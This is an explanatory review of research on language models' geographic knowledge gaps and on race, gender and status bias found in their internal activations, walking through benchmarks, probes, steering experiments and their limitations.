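Supplying the user's country only helps if the model has correct facts about that country. Lacking facts about a place is a different problem from portraying it negatively. If a model gives the wrong fertility rate for Chad, anyone can look up the correct figure, as could a model with web search. Researchers study these gaps in knowledge by grading a model's answers or by testing how well its activations distinguish one place from another.

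### Comparing answers with official statistics

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, for 11 World Bank statistics about each country, such as its population, unemployment and maternal mortality. With about 200 countries per statistic, each model faced 2,225 questions. The prompt gave one worked example, about Switzerland, and told the model to reply with only a number. Unlike the ratings from 0.0 to 9.9 that Manvi and colleagues collected, these answers are in real units, so the researchers could compare each one directly with the official figure:

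error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the World Bank's figure, averaged over the previous three years. If the figure is 40 and the model answers 30, the error is 10 / 40 = 0.25. If it answers 400, the error is 360 / 400 = 0.90. Dividing by the larger number keeps every error between 0 and 1, so one extreme answer can't dominate an average.

The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It rose from 0.346 for the richest group of countries to 0.480 for the poorest. The 15 countries with the smallest errors all had high incomes, and 13 of them were European. The 15 with the largest errors all had low incomes, and their errors were nearly three times as high. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions. To check that these gaps weren't due to chance, the researchers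 sorted the countries into seven random groups. For nearly all the models, errors differed far less between the random groups than between the real regions.

Some of the gap may come from the formula, which gives a larger error for the same mistake when the true figure is small. Suppose a model overstates two countries' carbon emissions by 0.2 tonnes per person. The error is 0.01 if the true figure is 15 tonnes, but 0.67 if it is 0.1 tonnes. Poor countries emit little, and carbon emissions were among the three statistics that contributed most to the gaps. On access to electricity, a model that always answers 100% does well on rich countries without knowing anything about them, because nearly everyone there has it.

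The formula also discards the direction of each error, so WorldBench can measure how wrong models are about a place but not whether they are biased for or against it. An average error of 0.46 for African countries could mean that models make them look worse off than they are, better off, or neither.

Moayeri and colleagues tested a Cohere model with and without web search, and the results suggest that missing information was the main problem. Search cut the model's average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. By contrast, the 650 answers in which models merely referred to the World Bank were no more accurate than the rest, with an average error of 0.465.

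### Newer models and Nigerian statistics

All 20 of those models are now out of date. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as Nigeria's fertility rate. The team translated the questions into English and adapted them for the United Kingdom and the United States. Each model answered the 100 questions in five languages for each of three countries, 1,500 in total, and Claude Opus 5 marked the answers right or wrong. This design distinguishes between a model that lacks a fact and one that has it but fails when the question is in Yorùbá, for example. The table shows average accuracy across the eight models.

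| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

The three strongest models scored between 66% and 79% on the American and British questions in English, but only 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones. Two small models adapted to African languages did worse, with 15% and 11%.

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters much more than language, because asking about Nigeria instead of the US lowers accuracy by 30 points in English, while asking Nigerian questions in Yorùbá instead of English lowers it by 9. The difference is smaller in proportion. Asking in Yorùbá loses 44% to 47% of the correct answers for each of the three countries, and asking about Nigeria instead of the US loses 60%. These figures are averages, and the effect of language varied widely between models.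 GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 kept nearly all their accuracy on British and American questions when asked in Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third.

In another test, the questions stayed in the Nigerian languages but the models could answer in English. Accuracy changed by less than two points, which rules out trouble with writing the answer as the reason for the errors. The models may still have had trouble understanding the questions, since they answered more of the same ones correctly when they read them in English. The researchers' conclusion that a model which fails on a question in Yorùbá does not know the fact is therefore too strong.

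The Nigerian questions also cover a narrow set of facts. Eighty-one of the 100 come from a single report on a 2024 health survey, and the models got only 8.6% of these right. They scored 59.8% on eleven questions about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation stands for. The survey's final report appeared in 2025, so some models may have had little chance to learn its contents. Afolabi and colleagues reply that questions about the 2006 census were no easier, with 9.2% answered correctly, but only three questions draw on that census.

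In their second, broader test, they put 6,689 questions in English about all 54 African countries to Claude Opus 5. Its overall accuracy ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. It scored 97.7% on politics and 95.8% on culture but 26.0% on statistics, so a test of only capitals, leaders and landmarks would overstate how well the model knows Africa.

Models struggle with numbers about places everywhere. Afolabi and colleagues cite a test of knowledge about US counties in which accuracy was 56.8% on descriptive questions and below 15.5% on numerical ones. This general weakness can't explain why models do so much better on the same kind of statistic for Britain than for Nigeria. The researchers suggest that African figures are published in tables in PDF reports, while models learn mostly from prose. British figures are first published in tables too, but journalists probably repeat them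 far more often. The researchers reject online prominence as the cause because models did equally well on the US and the UK, although the US has a much larger online presence. But that comparison may only show that extra text stops helping once a country already has plenty.

Tests of other kinds of knowledge find similar gaps:

- *Lists of facts.* In *ListQA* (2026), models of every family and size did worst on questions from Wikipedia content about Africa and Asia. South America was among the best regions, so the pattern isn't simply one of rich and poor. North America supplies 78% of the questions, which means that the overall score says little about the regions where models struggle most.
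- *Checking claims.* All the models in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) judged statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South.
- *Routes.* *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested how well models reconstruct journeys, and found differences of up to 50% between regions such as Africa and North America.
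- *Regions of one country.* Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *CARTE*, put 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica to 35 models, and accuracy differed between regions there too.

### Scoring the pattern of errors on a map

A model's average accuracy for a country or region depends on where the borders are drawn. In *GeoBs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead plot every test question at its coordinates and mark whether the model got it right. They then draw a circle around part of the map, divide it into pieces, and compare the share of right answers in each piece with the share in the whole circle. If errors are spread evenly, the shares should be about the same.

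They cut the circle in three ways, each of which can reveal a different pattern. Squares show whether errors gather in patches. Rings show whether accuracy changes with distance from the centre, and sectors, like slices of a cake, show whether it changes with direction. The score for one circle is:

score = Σ (n(k) / n) × D(k), with D(k) = Σ p × ln(p / q(k))

The first sum is over the pieces, where n(k) is the number of questions in piece k and n is the number in the whole circle. The second is over the two outcomes, right and wrong, where p is an outcome's share in the circle and q(k) is its share in the piece. D(k), known as *relative entropy*, is zero when the piece has the same mix of outcomes as the circle and grows as the two mixes become more different.

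Suppose a circle is divided into two halves with 50 questions each, and the model gets 50 of the 100 questions right. If it gets 25 right in each half, the score is 0. If it gets 40 right in one half and 10 in the other, D for each half is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.22, so the score is 0.22, even though accuracy is 50% in both cases. The score for a whole map is a weighted average over many circles.

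GPT-4o was the only general language model that Wang and colleagues tested, and its task was to classify satellite images. On one set of images, it was right 5.7% of the time and scored 3.8 for unequal accuracy between places, measured over map squares. The specialised image model CROMA was right 52.7% of the time but scored 61.5, while another, SatMAE, was right 64.8% of the time and scored 2.2. As with other tests of equal accuracy, a model can get a low score because it is inaccurate everywhere.

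The method has two limitations for comparing continents. The circles in this test had a radius of about 64 km, so the scores reflect differences between neighbouring areas and would hardly show a gap between Europe and Africa. Wang and colleagues also leave out circles in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, to avoid infinite scores, so an area where the model always fails adds nothing to its bias score. The satellite results don't show how evenly GPT-4o knows facts about places, but researchers could apply the same method to any set of answers with coordinates.

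### Reading coordinates from activations

A probe can detect information about a place even when that information never appears in the model's answers. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used probes to look for latitude and longitude in the Llama 2 models.

They began with the names of 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings, each of which had an English Wikipedia article with at least 5,000 views over three years. They fed each name to the model and saved the activations for its last token at every layer. In the largest model, each layer gives a list of 8,192 numbers. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

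predicted latitude = w(0) + w(1) × a(1) + w(2) × a(2) + … + w(8192) × a(8192)

where each a is an activation and each w is a weight. A second set of weights predicts longitude. The researchers fitted the weights on most of the places and tested them on the rest. The fitting procedure, *ridge regression*, looks for the weights that give the smallest value of:

Σ (true − predicted)² + λ × Σ w²

The first part is the total squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places, which matters because the probe has thousands of weights to adjust.

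The usual measure of success is R², which is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average location and 1 for a perfect one. On the world map, R² was 0.88 for the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.91 for the largest. The largest model's R² was lower at finer scales, at 0.86 for places within the US and 0.36 within New York City. The predictions improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

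A probe could get a good score without the model having anything like a map. The activations might contain only labels, such as "in Poland" or "in Kenya". The probe could learn from its training examples where each country is, and then put every Polish town in the middle of Poland.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether a probe could locate places in a country left out of its training data, repeating the test for each country. Because an error of 500 km matters more in a crowded region than in Siberia, they measured *proximity error*. For each place, this is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. A perfect prediction scores 0 and random ones average 0.5. For the largest model, the error was 0.071 when the country was in the training data and 0.164 when it was left out.

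A probe that relied only on country labels could not locate a country missing from its training data, so 0.164 is better than we would expect from such a probe. Its predictions for a missing country tended to lie in the right direction on the map but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned a spatial layout and the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They also accept that broader labels could produce the same result. If the activations contained "in Eastern Europe", for example, the probe could place Poland roughly from what it had learned about Slovakia and Ukraine.

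### What a successful probe proves

A successful probe shows that a place's coordinates can be computed from a model's activations, but they can also be computed from much simpler data. Gurnee and Tegmark cite work that recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) predicted coordinates by fitting probes to *static word vectors*, fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to appear near each other. Names of eastern places were more similar to British spellings such as "organising", and names of western places to American universities such as Purdue, so such words can help predict longitude without stating it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason: when a continuous property influences which words occur together, a linear probe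 can recover it from the resulting word vectors.

A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, so Gurnee and Tegmark switched off single neurons that tracked location in the smallest Llama 2 model. With one of them off, the model became much worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase about Mount Etna being among the tallest active volcanoes. They published only the ten passages where predictions worsened most for each neuron, which shows that each neuron affects some predictions but not how often.

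Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, ran a more direct test on GPT-Neo, a small open model. They gave it sentences such as "Paris is located in the country of" and edited the activations for the city's name at the 12th layer. When they changed the activations to bring the probe's prediction closer to the city's true coordinates, the model's accuracy at naming the country rose by only 0.18 percentage points. When they changed them in the opposite direction, accuracy fell almost to zero.

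Chen and colleagues suggest the difference arose because the model was already close to its best. But it had named the wrong country about half the time before the edit, so it had room to improve. The collapse is also ambiguous, because pushing activations further and further from their normal values can break a model in ways unrelated to geography.

In the most specific test, a separate classifier predicted a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. When the researchers edited the activations for Tokyo to match the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. Random damage would be unlikely to shift the scores in this pattern, so the coordinates seem to have some influence on the output. But the shift was too small to change the predicted country, so the model must rely mostly on other information, such as a direct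 association between Tokyo and Japan.

Another open question is how far this knowledge extends beyond places a model has already seen. Researchers usually test a probe on places scattered among those it was trained on, so nearly every test place has close neighbours in the training data. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) separated memory from generalisation. They trained three open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings, and kept whole areas of each city out of the training data. Some versions received the coordinates as text, and others received a *continuous encoding*, a list of 144 numbers designed to reflect how close locations are to each other. The table shows how similar GPT-OSS-20B's descriptions of locations in Los Angeles were to the real ones,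 where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Method | Locations seen in training | Areas kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates as text | 0.558 | 0.533 |
| Continuous encoding | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Copying the nearest listings | – | 0.521 |

The version with text coordinates and the version with a continuous encoding did equally well on locations they had seen, but the text version's performance dropped more in new areas. The continuous encoding also did better in new areas with the other two models, though by smaller margins. How well a model recalls known places is therefore a poor guide to what it can infer about places between them. Probes read coordinates more accurately from all the trained models than from the untrained ones, but the trained models still differed in how well they handled new areas, so readable coordinates don't guarantee that a model can generalise from them.

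Before this training, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.405 for Los Angeles, lower than the 0.441 for a description picked at random from the training data. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned little about the city. But the random descriptions had an advantage because they were already in the style of the listings.

Current chatbots also seem to know only roughly where places are. *GPSBench* (2026) gave 14 models a pair of coordinates and asked what was there, the reverse of what a probe does. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.5% of the time, the right province 72.9% and the right city 23.0%. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%. Small random changes to the coordinates made little difference to the results, which suggests that the models weren't just relying on memorised coordinates.

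### Where the internal map is least accurate

An R² of 0.91 is an average over the whole world. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) examined which places are located less accurately and whether the errors are more evenly spread in larger models. They took 39,504 places from Gurnee and Tegmark's collection and put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" They fitted a ridge probe to the activations for the last token of the name and tested it on 20% of the places. The models came from more than ten families, including GPT-2, BERT, Pythia and Llama 2.

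Even tiny models produced a recognisable world map, and the maps improved steadily with model size. Larger models also have longer lists of activations, which could make a probe's task easier. To check this, the researchers lengthened the lists by repeating the numbers in them. The predictions got slightly worse, so the improvement must have come from the information in the larger models. Training on many languages did not seem to help, as the multilingual model XLM-R did worse than English models of similar size.

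The mean squared error of the predicted coordinates was smaller for larger Pythia models on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink noticeably. For the one-billion-parameter model, errors were high in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and lowest around the latitudes of North America and Europe.

Two features of the method may have exaggerated this pattern. Longitude jumps from 180° east to 180° west in the middle of the Pacific, which Chen and colleagues identify as a problem for this kind of error measure. Fiji and Samoa are neighbours, but their longitudes differ by about 350 degrees, so a linear probe will predict locations in Oceania poorly however well the model encodes them. The places also come from English Wikipedia, and Gurnee and Tegmark warn that this skews them towards English-speaking countries. A probe trained on many British examples and few Bolivian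 ones will tend to predict British locations better, even if the model encodes both countries equally well.

Godey and colleagues then looked for a link with the training text. They could count how often each country's name appears in it because the Pythia models were trained on The Pile, a public collection. They searched 3.5 million documents and found 15 million mentions. They counted countries rather than individual places because place names are often ambiguous. A simple search for the Swiss town of Fully, for example, would count every use of the English word.

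Errors tended to be smaller for places in countries whose names appeared more often in the text, though the correlation was mild and, for the smallest model, not significant. A place's own population had no correlation with the error. Populous countries appear more often in the text (a correlation of 0.52), and the researchers conclude that the training data roughly follow population while the models' internal maps do not. But the result about the text uses the population of the country, while the result about errors uses the population of the town or city. A small town may be easy to locate because people write about its country a lot. The results therefore leave open whether people in populous countries are badly served.

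### Smaller errors, more inequality

To measure how unequal the errors are, Godey and colleagues used the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The standard formula is:

G = Σ |x(i) − x(j)| / (2 × N × Σ x(i))

The numerator sums over every pair of countries, counting each pair in both orders. N is the number of countries, and x(i) is the average error for country i. The formula printed in the paper omits the 2 in the denominator, an omission that would double every value. The coefficient rose with model size, both between countries and between continents, although errors fell on every continent.

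A larger model can be more accurate for every country and still have more unequal errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose a small model has errors of 1, 1 and 4 for three countries. The differences between pairs of countries are 0, 3 and 3, which add up to 12 when each pair counts twice, and the errors add up to 6. The Gini coefficient is 12 / (2 × 3 × 6) = 0.33. A larger model has errors of 0.4, 0.4 and 3. The differences now add up to 10.4 and the errors to 3.8, so the coefficient is 10.4 / (2 × 3 × 3.8) = 0.46. It is higher because the error fell by 60% for the first two countries but by only 25% for the third, whose error went from 4 times as large as the others' to 7.5 times as large.

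Squaring the errors makes the inequality look greater. If 1, 1 and 4 are squared errors, the predictions were off by 1, 1 and 2, which gives a coefficient of 0.17. For the larger model it would be 0.24, so inequality still rises, but both coefficients are lower than those calculated from squared errors.

Godey and colleagues describe the larger models as more biased because they measure inequality in relative terms. Moayeri and colleagues measure disparity as the highest average error minus the lowest. In the example, that difference falls from 3 to 2.6, so the larger model would be fairer by their measure. The absolute difference is more useful for someone in the third country who needs a correct location, because it shows how much worse their answers are than other people's. The Gini coefficient is more useful for a developer who wants to know whether a larger model will be as accurate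 for the worst-served countries as for the rest. In these models, which all date from 2023 or earlier, increasing the size did not achieve this.

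## Race, gender and status in a model's internal activations

A probe can recover a city's latitude from a model's activations, and similar methods find gender, race and social status there. Any test of outputs could therefore miss bias that is present internally. A model might treat the names Emily and Lakisha alike in its answers while still associating one of them with failure internally, and that association could affect its answers in an untested situation. This is a problem only if the internal association can affect what the model does, which researchers were already studying before ChatGPT was released.

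### A test of association between words

Older language software gave each word a *word embedding*, a static vector of about 300 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) used embeddings to imitate the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In that test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are much quicker when flowers are grouped with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed.

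The version for embeddings, the *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT), replaces reaction time with *cosine similarity*. This is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each word w, the test computes:

s(w) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

It then compares two sets of words, X and Y:

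d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

In a test for racial bias, X and Y are White and Black names, A is a list of pleasant words such as "love" and "peace", and B is a list of unpleasant ones. Here is an example with invented similarities:

| Name | Similarity to pleasant words | Similarity to unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
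| Greg | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Lakisha | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Jamal | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The average is 0.15 for the White names and −0.05 for the Black names, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.112, so the effect size is 0.20 / 0.112 = 1.79. Cohen's d normally divides by the spread within each group, but this version uses the spread across both groups together, so it can't exceed 2. If every score were a hundredth as large, d would still be 1.79, because it doesn't depend on the size of the similarities.

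Caliskan and colleagues measured associations between words in embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. White names were closer than Black names to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.50 for flowers compared with insects. With the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study, the effect size was 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Male names were closer than female names to career words as opposed to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. These figures are not comparable with those from human volunteers, because they are calculated across words rather than people.

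The same embeddings also contained accurate information. Across 50 American occupations, a related measure of how strongly an occupation's name was associated with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation. An association between "nurse" and "woman" may therefore reflect employment statistics, a stereotype or both, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

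*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the paper, describes how such associations could cause harm. A simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is would give a review a higher score if the actors had White names. The bias in the embeddings would lead directly to biased scores. Most programs, however, learn a further task on top of the embeddings, and may come to rely on an association or ignore it.

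### Whether internal scores predict behaviour

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 conference papers from 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences. They knew of none that had tested many researchers' assumption that a lower WEAT score meant a fairer program.

To test this, they made embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the training text, for example by removing some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper", or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart. They then trained a program on each set of embeddings and checked whether the embeddings' WEAT score was related to the program's gaps in precision and recall between groups. The programs either worked out whom a pronoun referred to, in English, or detected hate speech, in English and Spanish.

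No relation held consistently across the experiments. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec embeddings but not significant with fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, the correlation for recall was positive when the researchers moved the vectors and negative when they changed the training text. The Spanish tests showed no overall positive correlation for bias against women or against migrants. Even before any changes, precision with fastText was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

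This is partly because the two measurements don't always cover the same words. WEAT and the pronoun test both use common career words, but abusive tweets contain few of them. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the behavioural tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronouns, but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even when WEAT measured no bias (a score of 0), the pronoun program had an F1 gap of about 0.1.

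Results for language models are similar. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) trained five models to identify people's occupations from their biographies, and found that some internal measures tracked the models' bias closely and others less closely. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with biased behaviour when researchers computed both from the same texts. When the measure came from different texts, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour.

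Internal scores therefore seem to predict behaviour best when they are based on nearly the same words and texts as the task. That makes them less useful as a shortcut, because a researcher who already has the task can test the behaviour directly.

### Gender and occupation

In a modern language model, a name's activations depend on the rest of the text, so the name has no fixed vector. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) studied how occupations affect these activations in four small open models from 2024, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", averaged each word's activations over 6,000 sentences, and found the single direction along which the pairs differed most.

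To check that this direction captured gender, they used it to classify 470 first names as mostly male or mostly female. For Llama, classifying names by their position along the direction was 75% accurate, the same as using all of the model's activations. For Mistral, the direction alone was 68% accurate, compared with 74% for all of the activations, so it missed some of the information about gender.

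The researchers then gave the models prompts that stated a person's occupation and asked whether the person was male or female. Each prompt contained the name before and after the occupation, so they could compare the activations for the two mentions. After "nurse", the name's activations moved towards the female end of the direction, and after a male-dominated occupation they moved towards the male end. The models' answers shifted in the same way, mostly for names that both men and women have. The effect of the surrounding sentence on a name's activations helps to explain why an internal measure from one set of texts can fail on another.

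The main test used biographies from 28 occupations with the names and gendered pronouns removed. The researchers put all 470 names into 270 biographies per occupation and asked each model for the person's occupation, which took about 3.6 million prompts per model. One biography describes a person who works in food service, runs a nutrition coaching practice and writes a food blog. Llama answered "dietitian" when the name was Bonnie or Laquinta, but "personal trainer" when it was Duc or Hunter. The biography also mentions "becoming a new mom", so removing pronouns did not remove every sign of gender. Across all the biographies for each occupation, Llama identified dietitians correctly more often when they had feminine names, and pastors when they had masculine names.

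For each occupation, An and colleagues compared two correlations. The behavioural one is between how feminine a name is in real life and how often the model gets the occupation right. The internal one is between the name's position along the gender direction and the probability the model gives the right occupation. Across the 28 occupations, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral.

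The prediction looks moderately good partly because the two numbers overlap from the start. A name's position along the gender direction already correlates with its real-life gender, and the probability of the right occupation is closely related to how often the model chooses it. The internal number is therefore partly a measure of output. Even with this advantage, it missed biased behaviour for nurses and journalists and wrongly indicated bias for physicians and accountants. An employer who used it to decide which jobs to check would have skipped some where the model was biased.

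### Equal approval rates, different activations

A mortgage lender's model could have the opposite problem, where its decisions look fair but its activations don't. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers, studied this in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, mainly with Google's Gemma-3-12B. They wrote 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one had a White-associated name and the other a Black-associated one. The model had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

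The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decision differed in 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10, so the output showed no sign of bias.

The researchers then recorded the activations for the last token of every prompt, where the model produces its decision. For each layer l, they computed the average difference between the two versions:

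μ(l) = (1/N) × Σ (h(Black, i, l) − h(White, i, l))

Here N is the number of pairs and h(Black, i, l) is the list of activations at layer l for the Black-named application in pair i. The length of the *difference vector* μ grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this to mean that the model amplifies information about race, learns not to use it in decisions, and finally suppresses it as a kind of fail-safe.

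In the second half of the model, the difference grew mainly because all the activations did. It was about 1% of the size of the activations at layer 24, and still about 1% at layer 46, where the difference peaked. The final drop may have little to do with race. Gemma models rescale their activations to a standard size just before producing an answer, which would shrink any difference between two prompts. If the model were removing the difference, the cosine similarity between each pair's activations should rise in the last layer, but it dips slightly.

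### Adding the difference back

The size of a difference can't show whether it matters for the decision, so Tripathy and Buckmann used steering. They added a multiple of the difference vector to the activations at one layer and let the model finish:

h′(l) = h(l) + sign × α × μ(l)

A sign of +1 pushes the activations towards those for Black names, and −1 pushes them towards those for White names. The multiple, α, ranged from 5 to 40. They tried this on 100 matched pairs:

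| Applications | Push towards | Change tested | Result in Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with White names, approved | Black names | Approval to denial | Almost all changed at α = 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| 31 with Black names, approved | White names | Approval to denial | Little effect |
| 68 with White names, denied | Black names | Denial to approval | Little effect |
| 69 with Black names, denied | White names | Denial to approval | Little effect |

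The first and third rows suggest that a push towards Black names makes the model more likely to deny an application. If so, a push towards White names should have turned some denials of Black-named applicants into approvals, but it hardly did. The researchers conclude that the hidden bias works in only one direction. The denied applicants may instead have been further from the cut-off than the approved ones. The model denied almost three quarters of all applications, many of them presumably for poor credit, and the comparison doesn't match applicants on how close the decision was.

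The one-sided effect also differed between models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, whose decisions were equally fair, steering mostly changed the decisions for applicants with Black names, and it worked in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable changes. At the layers where it had any effect, the model gave "A" and "B" together less than half of the probability, a sign that steering had made its output incoherent.

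As a placebo, the researchers computed difference vectors from pairs of names of the same race. These vectors were much shorter, and steering with them changed far fewer approvals. The average difference between Black and White names is therefore larger than the difference between two sets of names of the same race, so it isn't produced by just any change of name. But steering multiplies the vector, and 40 times a short vector is a smaller push than 40 times a long one. The paper doesn't describe rescaling the placebo vectors to match the length of the race vectors, so their weaker effect may be due to their length or their direction.

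A similar problem affects an experiment that added difference vectors from late layers at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 changed every approval at only 10 times its natural size. The researchers take this as evidence that the late layers contain a strong signal about race, but that vector is much longer than layer 24's own, so the same multiple of it changes the activations far more.

### Does forty times the natural difference prove anything?

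Replacing a White name with a Black one moves the activations by about one difference vector on average, or about 1% of their size. The smallest push in the steering test was five times that. The largest, which changed nearly every approval, was forty times that, or about 40% of the size of the activations, which is more than any applicant's name would move them. The 1,500 matched applications already tested a difference of the size that names produce, and the approval rates were equal.

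The direction of the push matters as well as its size. A push of the same length towards White names left most approvals of Black-named applicants unchanged, so a large disturbance alone is not enough to make Gemma-3 deny a mortgage. The model's later layers evidently can use the direction in the decision. A further control would be to add vectors of the same length in random directions and count how many approvals change.

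It is less clear what the direction represents, because the vector reflects every average difference between 15 Black names and 15 White ones. The direction might combine race with assumed poverty, or with how common the names are. Tripathy and Buckmann also searched the activations with *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into separate features that people can try to interpret, and found no feature that clearly corresponded to race.

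The steering results are therefore good evidence that Gemma-3 could use this information against applicants with Black names, but not that it ordinarily does. The paper reports that deliberate adversarial changes could also make the model discriminate, which supports the view that its equal treatment is fragile. Even so, the direction of a hidden bias in one task does not reliably predict its direction in another. When Karvonen and Marks tested the same model on hiring with realistic prompts, it favoured Black applicants.

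The results also do not show that training for fairness hid an earlier bias. The base version of Gemma-3 approved every application regardless of credit score, apparently because it tended to output the letter "A", so there were no meaningful earlier decisions to compare.

### Who the model treats as competent

A difference between two groups of names could mean almost anything. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, began with something easier to interpret, a direction for expertise. They wrote sentences that an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others that a beginner might say. Subtracting the average activations for the beginners from those for the experts gives a vector e. The expertise score for any text is how far its activations lie along that vector:

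E = h · e / ‖e‖

where h is the list of activations for the last token of the text and ‖e‖ is the length of e. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, all from 2024.

Adding the vector to the activations generally made the models' answers to work-related questions more complex, and subtracting it made them simpler. The researchers also tested the vector on the hiring task and IT résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used. The table shows the share of candidates each model would hire.

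| Model | Pushed towards beginner | No steering | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The expertise direction clearly affects hiring, although pushing Gemma-2-9B towards expertise had no effect. But the models do not always base their decisions on it. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. Pushing the model along directions for adaptability and collaboration also changed its hiring rate.

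Fuentes and Mueller tested whether demographic labels affect the score by taking 100 questions from each of 20 occupations and adding a sentence in which the user states a gender, race or income level. Gemma-2-2B had higher expertise scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users, and low scores for White men. Because the favoured groups differed between the models, these results don't support a general claim that language models represent minorities as less competent.

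The evidence for these differences is also uncertain. The text says that expertise scores respond to race and gender, but the caption of the main results figure reports no significant differences between gender and race groups. The caption may refer only to answer complexity, which the same figure also shows, but it doesn't say so.

Fuentes and Mueller treat income as irrelevant to expertise if occupation and education stay the same. But the prompts that give only a demographic label don't state the user's occupation or education. Someone with a high income who asks about software design is perhaps more likely to be a senior engineer, so some difference between income groups could be reasonable. Prompts that also state the user's occupation are a better test. With these prompts, the gaps between groups generally narrowed for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but often widened for Gemma-2-9B.

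The researchers compared the expertise scores with the reading level of the answers, which they computed from sentence length, syllables and uncommon words. Reading level hardly changed with race or gender, and they concluded that tests of behaviour underestimate the bias inside the models. But reading level is a narrow measure of behaviour. Two answers can be equally hard to read while one gives worse advice, so the answers may still show bias that reading level doesn't measure.

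Users who said they had a high income got more complex answers in most occupations. Yet Gemma-2-9B's internal expertise scores were high for low-income users, which seems to be the opposite of the pattern in its answers. A prediction based on these scores of which users would get simpler explanations would have picked the wrong group.

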